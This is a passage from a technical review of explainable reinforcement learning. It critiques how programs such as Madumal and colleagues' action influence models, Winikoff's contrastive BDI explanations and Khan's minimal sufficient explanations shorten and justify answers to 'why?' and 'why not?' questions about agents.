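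*Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains* (McClure, Hilton and Sutton, 2007) reports four experiments on chains of events that ended badly, such as in a forest fire. Participants again judged voluntary actions to be better explanations than physical causes. How far people thought society could control each kind of cause accounted for this preference, while differences in how much each cause changed the probability of the outcome generally failed to predict it. Explaining a forest fire may help to prevent the next one, so it makes sense to name the person who started it. Someone asking about a StarCraft agent usually wants to understand its strategy, so there is less reason to expect the same preference.

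The kind of chain also matters. In an earlier experiment by Hilton and colleagues, described by Miller, ice on a road caused an accident. The ice could form because someone had deliberately sprayed the road, because someone had accidentally put water there, or because of a storm. Participants rated deliberate actions as the best explanations and natural events as the worst. When both causes were of the same type, participants showed little preference for the more recent one and saw both as necessary. The StarCraft chain resembles this case more than a row of falling dominoes, since depots only make a larger army possible and the agent still has to train it. If people see each step as necessary, a step's position in the chain is a weak reason for leaving it out.

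A cause can also be cut because it isn't necessary. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that people prefer necessary causes to sufficient ones. Miller illustrates this with beetles whose wings grow long at certain temperatures if they carry either of two mutations. The temperature is a better explanation than the mutation a given beetle has, because the other mutation would have had the same effect. By the same reasoning, if the agent could also turn its income into an army through another building, the listener loses little when the program leaves out barracks, but loses more if barracks are the only route. The graph shows whether there is another route, but the 2020 definition doesn't use that information.

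*Explanations in Causal Chains* (Nagel and Stephan, 2016) presents the most direct challenge to leaving out the middle of a causal chain. In two experiments, participants watched a single object of an unfamiliar kind, in which A always caused B and B always caused C. By default, they judged A to be crucial for C. After learning that A did not lead to C in this way in other objects of the same kind, they considered A a worse explanation. Nagel and Stephan propose that people accept a distant cause only if the mechanism connecting it to the outcome would survive small, unimportant changes in the circumstances. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* cites the study as evidence that distant causes matter to people's understanding, but does not mention this condition.

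The condition is a problem for the 2020 rule because long chains are usually fragile. If each link works 90% of the time, independently of the others, a depot's effect on the enemy, which passes through two links, occurs 81% of the time (0.9²). A worker's effect on enemy buildings passes through five links and occurs only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The rule cuts the middle of the longer chain, so the explainee sees that its ends are connected but not the steps where the connection could fail.

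A rule based on Nagel and Stephan's finding would keep the step that is least likely to follow from the one before it. If the agent often collects money without building barracks, training an extra worker often doesn't lead to barracks, so the explanation for training one should mention them. If the agent always spends its money on barracks straight away, leaving them out is less risky. The program could use existing training records to estimate how often each step follows the one before, without knowing anything about the explainee.

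## Answering "why not?" by telling only the difference

A program that starts out knowing nothing about the explainee can still learn something from the question. A person who asks "why did it build supply depots and not barracks?" expected barracks. They presumably know why an agent would build anything, and want to know only why it chose depots. The answer can therefore leave out whatever depots and barracks have in common. Madumal and colleagues cover "why not?" questions as well as "why?" because Lim, Dey and Avrahami found in 2009 that people want answers to these two questions most.

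### The difference condition

The shorter answer draws on Peter Lipton's difference condition. Lipton argued that to explain why P happened rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart among the events that led to Q not happening.

In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) translates the condition into structural causal models. His example is a program that identifies small creatures in pictures from five features. A bee has six legs, a stinger, five eyes, compound eyes and four wings. A fly has the same legs and eyes, but no stinger and only two wings. All five features are causes of the program calling a picture a bee, but only the stinger and the number of wings explain why it said "bee" rather than "fly".

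Formally, a contrastive cause is a pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩. X is a set of variables, x gives their actual values and y gives the values that would have led to the foil. Miller sets five conditions:

1. X = x is at least part of a cause of what happened.
2. The foil did not happen.
3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, X = y is at least part of a cause of the foil.
4. (X = x) ∩ (X = y) = ∅, so no variable has the same value on both sides.
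5. X is as large as the other conditions permit.

The fourth is the difference condition, and it does the shortening. The fifth ensures that the answer doesn't omit a real difference.

The philosopher Dennis Temple objected that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", in which case a full explanation of each half would answer it. Lipton replied that people can often answer the contrastive question without being able to explain either half. In Miller's example, someone who knows only the number of wings can explain why the picture shows a bee and not a fly, but not why it shows a bee, since the other four features matter too.

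The dispute matters in practice because Miller finds that many programs answer a contrastive question with two full explanations. For depots and barracks, that would mean eight values. Six of them would be the army, the destroyed units and the destroyed buildings, each listed twice, and the listener would have to find the difference without help.

### Depots instead of barracks

Madumal and colleagues apply the difference condition in two steps. The program first creates a counterfactual instantiation, a copy of the action influence model filled in for the hypothetical case where the agent chooses the foil. By their definition, the variables before the foil action in the graph keep their current values, and the program uses the structural equations to calculate the variables after it along the foil's causal chain. They informally describe the result as the "optimal" conditions for choosing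 the foil.

The program then compares two minimally complete explanations. One, X = x, explains the agent's action in the actual state. The other, Y = y, explains the foil in the counterfactual state. The minimally complete contrastive explanation is the tuple

(X′ = x′, Y′ = y′, Xᵣ = xᵣ)

where X′ is the largest set of variables in X for which (X′ = x′) ∩ (Y′ = y′) = ∅. The program contrasts the values x′ with y′ and adds the reward variables Xᵣ of the action taken, to supply the goal. Madumal and colleagues actually print "≠ ∅", which would require the two sides to overlap. This must be a slip, since they explain in the next sentence that they want only the things that differ, and they cite Miller's condition.

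In their example, the agent has built a supply depot and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. These are the values in the two states:

| Variable | Actual state | State in which the agent would build barracks |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 12 | 12 |
| Supply depots | 1 | 3 |
| Barracks | 2 | 2 |
| Ally units | 22 | 22 |
| Destroyed units | 10 | 10 |
| Destroyed buildings | 7 | 7 |

Five of the six variables are equal and drop out of the comparison, which leaves one depot against three. The program then puts the two reward variables back, although they are equal too, and the result is

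([supply depots = 1], [supply depots = 3], [destroyed units = 10, destroyed buildings = 7])

A text template turns this into a sentence: building a depot is more desirable, in order to have more depots, as the goal is to have more destroyed units and buildings. The sentence omits the most useful part of the tuple. It mentions neither barracks nor the number three, so it would answer a plain "why?" equally well. "It has only one depot, and with three it would have built barracks" is shorter and more informative, and it gives the listener a prediction to check as the game goes on.

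The answer leaves out the army because it is the same size in both states. That is reasonable if the questioner expected barracks because they know that barracks produce soldiers. But if they picked barracks from a menu without knowing what either building does, the answer is missing the link that made the plain explanation make sense.

The source of the three is also unclear. Depots don't come before the action of building barracks in the graph and aren't on its causal chain, so the definition gives no way to calculate a new value for them. A program that followed the definition literally would simulate building barracks, which would raise their number from 2 to 3. With the invented equation used earlier (4 + 5S + 8B), the army would then grow to 4 + 5 + 24 = 33. The program would be comparing current values with forecasts, such as 22 soldiers now with 33 later. The numbers of destroyed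 units and buildings would probably differ too, so the comparison would eliminate hardly any variables.

Madumal and colleagues say later in the paper that the example needs the "optimal/maximum value" of depots at that moment, but they don't explain how to find it. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* loosens the definition to allow any values that could have occurred under the foil, and gets its counterfactuals from a decision tree.

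The underlying problem seems to be that Lipton's condition concerns the causes of an event, while the chains in an action influence model trace an action's effects. Having three depots would be a reason for the agent to choose barracks, but simulating the effects of barracks won't reveal that reason. A program could find the number more directly by adding depots to the current state one at a time and looking up which action the policy gives. If the policy switched to barracks at three, the program would have checked the answer against the agent itself.

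Some questions don't involve a hypothetical state. Miller distinguishes "why P rather than Q?" from "why P now, but Q on another occasion?", where both events happened. Suppose the agent builds a depot now but built barracks in an earlier game, and a viewer asks why. The program can read both states from its records and report how they differ, without simulating anything. The 2020 definitions don't cover this kind of question, although someone who has watched an agent for a while might naturally ask it.

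### Treating the question as a filter

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) shortens answers in a similar way for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A programmer writes out these agents' goals and plans as a tree, with actions at the ends of the branches, rather than having them learn by reinforcement. At some points in the tree the agent must carry out everything below, and at others it chooses one of several options. Because the tree records the options and the conditions attached to them, a program can read the agent's reasons directly from it.

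In Winikoff's example, an agent wants coffee. It can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen, for which it needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. It can get better coffee from Ann's office if she is in, or good coffee from a shop if it has money. The agent fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. At the time, the colleague's card is available and the agent has money, but Ann is out. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" contains six factors:

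- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had a card of its own.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

When asked "Why did you get your own card instead of your colleague's?", the program answers only that the agent had its own card and preferred it to the colleague's.

Winikoff uses the foil to filter the full answer. The program finds the lowest point in the tree where the branches to the action and the foil separate. Goals and conditions above that point apply to both, so it removes them. It keeps the reasons for the choice made there and those further down the branch the agent took. It also removes the conditions that earlier actions required. Winikoff justifies this with Grice's rules of conversation, arguing that a questioner surprised by an earlier action would have asked about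 that one.

How much the filter removes depends on the foil. If the question is "why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?", the branches separate at the top of the tree, and Winikoff's rules keep all six factors. The answer still mentions that Ann was out and that the agent prefers its own card to a colleague's, neither of which explains why it didn't go to the shop. Lipton observed that people tend to contrast things that are closely related. In Miller's example, they are more likely to ask why a bird is a crow rather than a magpie than why it is a crow rather than an emu. If the same holds for actions, most questions will name a nearby foil and the filter will work well.

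To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each, at most five levels deep and with two to five branches at every goal. He based these settings on a published tree for a robot that makes pancakes. For every action in every tree, the program produced the full explanation and a contrastive one for each possible foil. Once the full explanation exceeded about ten factors, the median size of the contrastive one stayed roughly constant, so the reduction grew with the length of the full explanation. Contrastive explanations were also substantially shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for an elevator controller and one for a logistics task.

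The flat median makes sense because a full explanation gets longer with every earlier action and every level of the tree above the choice, and these are mostly the factors that the filter removes. The test counted every possible foil equally, including remote ones, so the typical reduction may be larger if people favor close alternatives. However, the test measured only length. A contrastive answer can never be longer than the full one, because it contains only factors selected from the full one, and the number of factors doesn't show whether the program kept the right ones.

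A reinforcement learning agent has no such tree. Winikoff suggests one could perhaps build a graph of an agent's observed behavior and attribute beliefs and intentions to it. But the causal graph already offers something comparable, since the chains of two actions often merge. Suppose someone asks why the agent trained a worker instead of building barracks. The worker's six-level chain, which ends in destroyed buildings, runs through barracks, so the two chains are identical from there on. They differ only in workers and income, so the answer is "more workers bring in more money, and money pays for barracks".

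That answer includes income, one of the links that a newcomer needs but the plain minimally complete explanation omits. The 2020 definition would also omit it, because it cuts the two explanations, removing income, before comparing them. Comparing the complete chains first and cutting afterwards would keep it.

### Wrong and unstated foils

Miller retells a story in which a journalist asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton supposedly replied, "That's where the money is." His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything.

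A program makes the same mistake when it uses a foil the explainee never considered. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, the pancake robot turns a pancake with a spatula. The full explanation includes the fact that the first side is ready. The program used tossing the pancake in the air as the foil, so the contrastive explanation is just "because I have a spatula". The filter removed the pancake's readiness because both methods require it, but someone wondering why the robot didn't wait a little longer would need that reason.

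A scenario with a rescue drone has a similar problem. The drone has agreed to guide a rescuer, but its battery is low, so it heads for a charging station. The contrastive explanation is that it did this instead of charging because it wasn't at the station yet. An observer would more likely ask why it wasn't guiding the rescuer, and the explanation omits the low battery, which would answer that. Participants in Winikoff's study preferred the full explanation in both scenarios, and he suggests that the unexpected foil is a plausible reason in the pancake scenario.

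Lipton's account predicts such failures. He held that a contrastive explanation assumes that either P or Q was going to happen, and that it generally fails for someone who doesn't share this assumption. "Because I have a spatula" assumes that the robot was going to turn the pancake now, one way or another. Similarly, "it has only one depot, and with three it would have built barracks" assumes that the agent was going to build something, so it doesn't help a viewer who thought that an army of 22 should attack.

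The person asking may also name a foil that was impossible. Miller's definition then yields no difference, because no situation in the model leads to the foil, and he thinks the right response is to point out that it couldn't have happened. For example, if a StarCraft player has no depot, the answer to "why not build barracks?" is that the game doesn't allow it. The hand-drawn graph doesn't contain that rule, so the 2020 program would instead explain why a depot was "more desirable" than something the agent couldn't do. Winikoff's trees do record such conditions, so the answer to why the coffee agent didn't go to Ann's office includes the fact that she was out.

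Often people don't state a foil. In that case, Winikoff's program collects every action that the agent could have taken as the first step of another option, and removes a factor only if it would remove it for all of those foils. This combines the answers to all the possible contrastive questions, which is safe but can make the explanation longer again. For example, the agent that fetched its own card could have started by getting the colleague's card, going to the shop or going to Ann's office. Explaining why it didn't go to the shop takes all six factors, so the combined answer is as long as the full explanation.

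The program could instead guess a single foil, such as the action the agent rated second best. The answer would be short, but a newcomer's expectations may have little to do with what the agent nearly did. If the program does guess, it should at least name the foil in its answer so the person asking can see when it has answered a different question. The contrastive answer about the spatula, for example, didn't mention tossing the pancake.

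Winikoff recommends letting the user specify the foil. That is easy in the simplified StarCraft game, where the agent has only three other actions at any moment. It is much harder in BipedalWalker, where the two-legged robot has infinitely many alternatives at each step and nobody could put most of them into words. Some people who ask "why?" also have no particular alternative in mind, perhaps because they don't yet know what else the agent could have done.

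## Adding the agent's own reasons and the actions it is preparing

In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Madumal and colleagues tried to fill two gaps in their 2020 model. The model's equations describe the game rather than the agent, so its explanations show why an action would be a good idea but not why the agent chose it. The explanations also omit the later actions that the current one makes possible.

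The benefits of an action and the agent's reason for taking it are easy to confuse because they usually match in a well-trained agent. But an agent could build a depot every 30 seconds, whatever the size of its army. More depots would still allow a larger army, so the 2020 model would explain this agent's depots exactly as it explains those of an agent that builds them in response to the size of its army. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, draw a similar distinction between an agent's behavior (its decision to take an action in a given situation) and the outcomes, such as reward, and argue that explanations can mislead when researchers confuse the two.

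### What people mention when they explain an agent

The evidence for the second gap comes from an online study of 30 people who watched an agent play StarCraft II. Ten saw only the video, ten also received explanations based on the agent's states and actions, and ten received causal explanations from the 2020 model. They then watched new clips, predicted the agent's next action and explained its behavior in their own words. Each participant did this eight times, producing 240 explanations.

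The researchers tagged each passage with the concepts it contained. Participants mentioned the agent's actions and features of its situation most often. "Temporal" remarks came third, and the researchers interpret these as references to future actions. One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks "so that it can then train soldiers to engage in attacks". Causal remarks appeared in all three groups, including the one that received no explanations.

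The study's design may have inflated the number of temporal remarks. Participants wrote each explanation on the same page where they predicted the agent's next action, so they were already thinking about what it would do next. A remark such as "it will most likely continue to attack" predicts an action without implying that one action makes another possible. The study shows that people readily think about an agent's next steps, but it doesn't show how often someone who asks "why?" wants to hear about them.

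Madumal and colleagues recognized in these remarks what the psychologists Denis Hilton, John McClure and Ben Slugoski call an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. In the accident on the icy road, for example, the storm enabled the ice to form, and the ice caused the accident. In StarCraft, building barracks enables the agent to train soldiers, and training soldiers enlarges the army. Training soldiers is the distal action, the later action that depends most on the current one.

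In the 2020 graph, the arrow from barracks to ally units is labelled "train", but the explanations mention only the variables. A newcomer who hears that more barracks lead to more army units could think that barracks produce soldiers by themselves, and naming the distal action would correct this.

### A tree that imitates the agent

Madumal and colleagues fill the first gap with a surrogate policy, a simple, readable model trained to imitate the agent's choices. Their surrogate is a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the state, such as whether the agent has more than two barracks, until it reaches a leaf that gives an action. They train the tree on states and actions recorded during the agent's own training, including early mistakes that the finished agent no longer makes.

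An unrestricted tree can contain many questions, so the method allows only as many leaves as the agent has actions. A tree of yes-or-no questions always has one question fewer than it has leaves. The StarCraft tree therefore has four leaves and three questions.

To explain an action, the program follows the tree's path for the current state and collects the variables it tests, called decision nodes. It then keeps only those that also lie on the action's causal chain. The new minimally complete explanation is the pair

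(Xᵣ = xᵣ, N = n), where N = D ∩ C

Here Xᵣ contains the reward variables as before, D contains the decision nodes, and C contains the intermediate variables on the causal chain.

Suppose the agent has four army units and three barracks, and someone asks why it is building a supply depot. In the tree, the agent builds a depot when it has at most five army units and more than two barracks, so D = {ally units, barracks}. The causal chain runs from supply depots through ally units to destroyed units and destroyed buildings, so C = {ally units}. The only variable in both sets is ally units, and the explanation is "because it has four army units and the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings".

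The paper's text names barracks as the common variable, but barracks aren't on the chain. Its printed example correctly uses ally units. (The example also gives the agent just one barracks, in which case the same tree would have built barracks instead of a depot.)

Unlike the 2020 explanation, this one leaves out the head node and doesn't mention depots. It also gives the number four without the tree's threshold of five, so a newcomer can't tell whether four is few or many. A clearer version would be "Because it has only four army units, and it builds depots when it has five or fewer", although this would still omit the condition on barracks.

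Madumal and colleagues added the causal filter to remove variables that are causally irrelevant to the action. But the filter keeps only variables that the action affects, and an agent often acts because of something it can't affect. Suppose the coffee robot fetches an umbrella because it is raining, and its graph has an arrow from having an umbrella to being wet. The tree would test for rain, but rain isn't on the chain that starts from the umbrella, so the filter would delete the only reason most people would give.

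The same thing happens with attacking in StarCraft. An attack changes the reward variables directly, so its chain has no intermediate variables and N is always empty. Even if the tree selects an attack only when the army is large, the explanation includes only the goal. The filter therefore removes some of the reasons the tree was meant to supply.

For a "why not?" question, the program looks for a small change that would alter the tree's output. Suppose the agent has three barracks and builds a depot, and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The program starts with the test nearest the leaf, which checks whether there are more than two barracks, and moves the number just past the threshold, to 2 − 0.01 = 1.99. The tree's output changes to barracks, so the program contrasts 3 with 1.99. In whole numbers, the explanation is that the agent already has three barracks and would have built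 another if it had two. This requires counting the head node as part of the chain, which doesn't change the depot explanation above. The 2020 definition gave no workable way to find such a number.

The researchers measured how well the tree imitates the agent in the same six domains as in 2020, again comparing predicted with actual actions over 100 episodes.

| Domain | Best structural equations | Tree with limited leaves | Unlimited tree |
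|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% | 86.0% |

The limited tree was more accurate than the equations in every environment, by 19 percentage points in MountainCar but by less than one in LunarLander. It has an advantage because, unlike the equations, it learns to predict actions directly. Limiting the number of leaves never reduced accuracy by much, and it improved accuracy in StarCraft, where the unlimited tree had probably overfit the training data.

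CartPole has two actions, so its decision tree can have only one split, which predicts the agent's choice about 97% of the time. Every explanation in CartPole can therefore mention only the variable used in that split. The number of actions here sets the maximum length of an explanation, regardless of what the explainee needs.

### Predicting the action that comes next

A recurrent neural network predicts the distal action and the expected reward from the agent's recent states and actions, reading them one step at a time and carrying information forward. The network learns from recorded sequences that end with the last action of a causal chain, which in StarCraft is an attack. The program includes the predicted action only if it belongs to the causal chain of the current action. A minimally complete distal explanation consists of the reward variables, the variables selected with the tree,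 and the distal action.

In the paper's main example, the agent trains a marine (a type of soldier) and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The tree singles out the number of ally units, which is 10 in the actual state and 5 in the state where the agent would have built barracks. The network predicts that the agent will attack. The 2020 model's explanation would be that training a marine is more desirable because it gives the agent more ally units, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The distal explanation instead gives the purpose as "to enable the action attack" and adds that the number of ally units is below "the optimal number 18".

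The 18 doesn't match either value from the tree. If the agent would have built barracks with five units, the answer should be that it already has ten. The printed sentence instead suggests that the agent is working toward an army of 18, but nothing in the example supports that.

"Enable" is also too strong here, because an agent with ten army units can already attack. The network learns which action tends to follow the current one, but that action need not depend on it. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction is an approximation, since a model-free agent has no list of preconditions. Checking the prediction against the causal chain doesn't help much, because every chain in this graph ends with an attack. It would be better to test whether the agent could still take the later action if it skipped the current one. Building the first barracks would count as enabling the agent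 to train soldiers, because it can't train them without one.

The distal model also depends on a hand-drawn graph, which Krajna and colleagues identify as its weakness. The StarCraft graph omits the rule that barracks require a depot, so the program would discard a correct prediction that the agent was building its first depot so it could build barracks.

How much a distal action adds also depends on how far ahead it lies. In the six-level chain that starts with workers, "It trained a worker so that it can build barracks" restores one of the omitted links and lets a newcomer guess another, since building barracks must take resources. "It trained a worker so that it can attack" mostly repeats the goal and could strengthen the false impression that workers fight.

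*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) predicts the future in more detail. Its method learns the expected outcome of each action at every time step up to a chosen horizon, including actions the agent wouldn't choose, so a person can compare two actions step by step. This could show when an attack is likely, which a single distal action doesn't. But a horizon of 20 steps produces 20 values for each outcome, so someone would again have to decide which ones to mention.

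### Whether the extra item helps

Madumal and colleagues tested the distal model with 90 participants in three scenarios they built with StarCraft II. In the adversarial scenario, the agent tries to destroy an enemy base. In the rescue scenario, it finds a missing unit and flies it home. In the collaborative scenario, the agent and the participant control separate parts of the map and construct a series of buildings to get an elite unit, which the participant then transports to a base.

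Every participant saw all three scenarios, one without explanations, one with causal explanations from the 2020 model and one with distal explanations. The combinations varied between participants, so 30 people saw each scenario with each type of explanation. They watched short clips and could ask as many "why?" and "why not?" questions as they liked. They then watched four new clips and chose the next action from three options, or answered "I don't know". In the adversarial and rescue scenarios, they predicted what the agent would do next, while in the collaborative one they chose what they would do themselves.

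| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal | Distal against causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% | 53% | 60% | p = 0.297 |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% | p = 0.095 |
| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% | p < 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if both types of explanation were equally good. The paper gives the score for causal explanations in the adversarial scenario as 53% in one comparison and 50% in another, but its test statistic fits 53%. Distal explanations did significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative scenario.

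A moderate benefit from distal explanations is still quite possible given the other two results, but the study was too small to establish it. Each percentage comes from 120 predictions. If these are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rescue scenario runs from about 2 percentage points in favor of causal explanations to 20 in favor of distal ones.

Madumal and colleagues write that they don't know why the collaborative scenario benefited so much more. One possible reason is that its buildings depend on one another, so knowing what the agent is preparing helps a partner choose a useful action. In the adversarial scenario, the distal action is often an attack, which most viewers could guess.

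Participants' ratings followed a similar pattern. In the collaborative scenario, 40% of ratings gave distal explanations the top score for completeness, compared with 20% for causal ones, and the differences for sufficiency, satisfaction and understanding were about as large. In the adversarial scenario only sufficiency differed significantly (56% against 40%), and in the rescue scenario none of the measures did.

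The added distal action may not account for the whole increase in accuracy from 50% to 81%, because the distal explanations, unlike the causal ones, also take their variables and contrasting values from a tree and can leave out the head node. To isolate the effect of the distal action, an experiment would have to give two groups the same causal explanation and add the distal action for only one of them.

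Some indirect evidence suggests that the reasons for an agent's current action don't give people enough information about its next one. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) also imitate an agent with a decision tree, then have a language model put the tree's path into words. They tested the explanations on simulated rescue agents by asking a language model to predict the next action. For agents that gave priority to clearing rubble and treating victims, the predictions were right in 80% of cases when the current goal lay further ahead, but in only 40% when the current action would complete that goal. Zhang, Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the path, which covers only the agent's current decision. Each figure comes from just 20 cases, but an explanation is most likely to need a distal action when the agent is about to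 complete its current goal.

### Reasons the agent may not have had

The tree's reasons for an action may differ from the agent's. In LunarLander, the tree chooses a different action from the agent about 27% of the time, and its path then leads to an action the agent didn't take. The definition of the distal model doesn't cover this case. A program could at least withhold the reason when the two actions differ.

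A larger tree doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree imitates an agent that switches connections in a power grid. The tree has 100 leaves and is up to 18 questions deep, yet it matched the agent's preferred action in only 78.3% of test states. An explanation with 18 conditions is too long to be minimal, and it could still explain an action the agent doesn't prefer.

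Average accuracy also counts every step equally, but people are more likely to ask about surprising actions, and a small tree is probably more likely to get those wrong. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a related problem with neural networks that predict numbers. Simple surrogates could match a network's outputs closely but fail to reproduce its gains in accuracy over simpler models.

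Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the tree and the agent have the same reasons. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to imitate the same optimal taxi driver, who has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They proved that 82 of the networks behaved identically in every situation that could arise. But those networks differed in how strongly each input affected their choices. For example, fuel was the second most important input in some, while the taxi's horizontal position was second in others.

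These differences in ranking were fairly small, but the networks had learned different things. When Gross and colleagues gave five of the networks seven jobs instead of five, one always succeeded, one succeeded 94% of the time, one 18%, and two never did. A decision tree that copies an agent's recorded choices may likewise match every record on a different basis from the agent's, and then mislead people about what the agent will do in a new situation. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang and colleagues accept this limit for their learned graphs, which they intend to match an agent's behavior in the recorded games, not to recover its internal reasoning.

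Surrogates can still reveal an agent's real priorities. The rescue agents that Zhang, Guo and colleagues studied followed hand-written rules, so the researchers knew what those priorities were. In some situations, an agent that prioritized exploring rooms would make the same move as one that prioritized clearing rubble. For the exploring agents, explanations based on the tree identified the right strategy in 90% of these cases. Explanations based on recorded states and actions never did, because the language model defaulted to treating rescue as the agents' priority. This result may be optimistic, since hand-written rules are presumably easier for a tree to copy than a neural network's policy.

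People can't be expected to notice when an explanation's reasons are wrong. In the same paper's study with 29 participants, the tree-based explanations helped participants predict the agent's next action, but they couldn't reliably tell which explanations contained false statements. Some realized that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it at least as much as the correct one, because it could have been true of another agent.

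A program can check a reason by testing it on the agent. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafts an explanation and splits it into separate claims. The system tests each claim by editing the state and running the agent's policy on it. For example, if the claim is that the agent built a depot because it had only four army units, the system could change the four to ten and see whether the agent still builds a depot. If it does, the system removes or rewrites the claim.

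They evaluated this in Crafter, a survival game, with 41 questions about three agents that had different priorities. An evaluator used each explanation to predict what the agent would do in edited states, and the researchers compared the predictions with the policy's actual choices. Verification raised the share of correct predictions from 17% to 46%. For questions about the agent's future plans, which are closest to distal explanations, the share rose from 15% to 48%. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft without testing it hardly helped (18%). Explanations were almost equally fluent with and without verification, so fluency did not indicate which ones were faithful. However, the system and the evaluation both rely on edited states, which probably favors the method.

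*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) doesn't use a surrogate. Its program changes the current state one small step at a time and queries the policy after each change, until it finds the smallest changes that lead to a different action. The result is exact because every part of it comes from the policy. In one example, a trained taxi agent picks up a passenger. Moving the taxi or the passenger to another location changes the action, but changing the destination doesn't.

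The search requires discrete variables, such as counts or positions on a grid, and it takes longer when many nearby states lead to the same action. It also includes states that could never occur in the game. People may not care what the agent would do in those states, but they can reveal differences that ordinary play doesn't. The 82 taxi networks behaved identically only in situations that could arise within five jobs, so changing the number of completed jobs to six might have revealed differences between some of them. In the simplified StarCraft game, where most variables are counts, this kind of search could replace the tree in the distal model. The program would still need the causal graph for the goal and the recurrent network for the distal action.

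## Choosing the fewest reasons that justify the action

A minimal sufficient explanation must contain enough to justify the action, which the 2020 definition doesn't require. It is the smallest set of reasons that together show the chosen action to be better than the alternative. *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) introduced the idea for planning systems, which, unlike the StarCraft agent, already have the probability and reward of each outcome.

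### Adding up the reasons for a recommendation

Their main example advises students at the University of Waterloo on which two elective courses to take next. A student has three terms to pass six electives, with at least one in each of three areas. The designers estimated the chances of each grade from the records of 14,000 students. The system earns rewards for meeting two degree requirements.

The program explains a recommendation by filling in sentence templates. Each sentence names a scenario, such as "six courses completed by the final term", and gives the number of times λ that the student can expect to reach it. There are three templates:

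- The action leads to the scenario about λ times, more (or less) often than any other action.
- The action leads to it about λ times, as often (or as rarely) as any other action.
- The action leads to it about λ times.

The program uses the first template only if the margin is large, which in their implementation means twice the next highest frequency.

One such sentence may prove little, because a poor choice of courses can also have the highest chance of reaching some attractive scenario. Khan and colleagues therefore split the value of the best action into terms, each of which multiplies a scenario's frequency by its reward:

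V = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + …

For an explanation that includes only the set E of these terms, the program calculates

V_E = Σ(i in E) λᵢrᵢ + Σ(j not in E) λⱼr_min

where r_min is the lowest reward possible for the term in question. In other words, it assumes that everything left out of the explanation goes as badly as it can. The explanation is sufficient if V_E is higher than Q(s, a) for every other action a. Q(s, a), the Q-value, is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. To find the fewest terms, the program ranks them by λ(r − r_min), which is what each one adds to V_E, and includes them from the top until the explanation is sufficient.

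Suppose, with invented numbers, that passing six electives is worth 100, covering three areas is worth 50, and missing either requirement is worth 0. The recommended pair of courses has frequencies of 0.86 and 0.90 for meeting these requirements, so its value is 86 + 45 = 131. If the best alternative has frequencies of 0.40 and 0.80, its value is 40 + 40 = 80. The first requirement alone contributes 86 to the recommended pair's value, which is more than 80, so one sentence is enough. If the best alternative instead had frequencies of 0.60 and 0.95, its value would be 60 + 47.5 = 107.5, and the program would need both sentences.

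The length of the explanation therefore depends on how close the decision was. In Khan and colleagues' tests on course advising, one of the four possible terms was enough in 134 states, and two were enough in another 48. On average, the second-best action was worth 46% as much as the best in the one-term states and 81% as much in the two-term states. In their tests of a system that prompts people with dementia as they wash their hands, none of the 382 starting states needed more than six of the 19 possible terms.

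The explanations' template wording is less convincing than the arithmetic. One explanation reads, in effect, that taking CS343 and CS448 is best because it leads to six completed courses about 0.86 times, "as high as any other action". This understates the action's advantage, because a single term can pass the test only if the recommended action reaches that scenario more often than every alternative. In the handwashing example, doing nothing leads to a state without a prompt "about 12.71 times". This count is discounted, and over 100 steps with γ = 0.95 the counts for all scenarios add up to only about 20, which a caregiver could hardly guess.

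More importantly, the sentences omit the rewards, the worst cases and the value of the next-best action. Without them, the student has to trust that the explanation is sufficient, though a program that has them can verify it.

Khan and colleagues showed 37 students three recommendations with computed explanations and two with explanations written by human advisors. The computed explanations received 111 responses. Students understood the explanation without further information in 59% of these responses, and said it added information that helped with the decision in 71%. But they wanted more information in 69%, mainly because the model left out interests, career plans and course difficulty. Students initially disagreed with 26 recommendations, and the explanations changed their minds about nine.

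When asked which was most convincing, 57% of students chose the advisor's and the program's explanations together, 32% the advisor's alone and 11% the program's alone. These opinions don't measure understanding. The study also didn't compare the minimal set with a longer or shorter one, so it provides no evidence that the inequality gives the right length. Madumal and colleagues later used Khan's templates as a baseline in their study with 120 participants.

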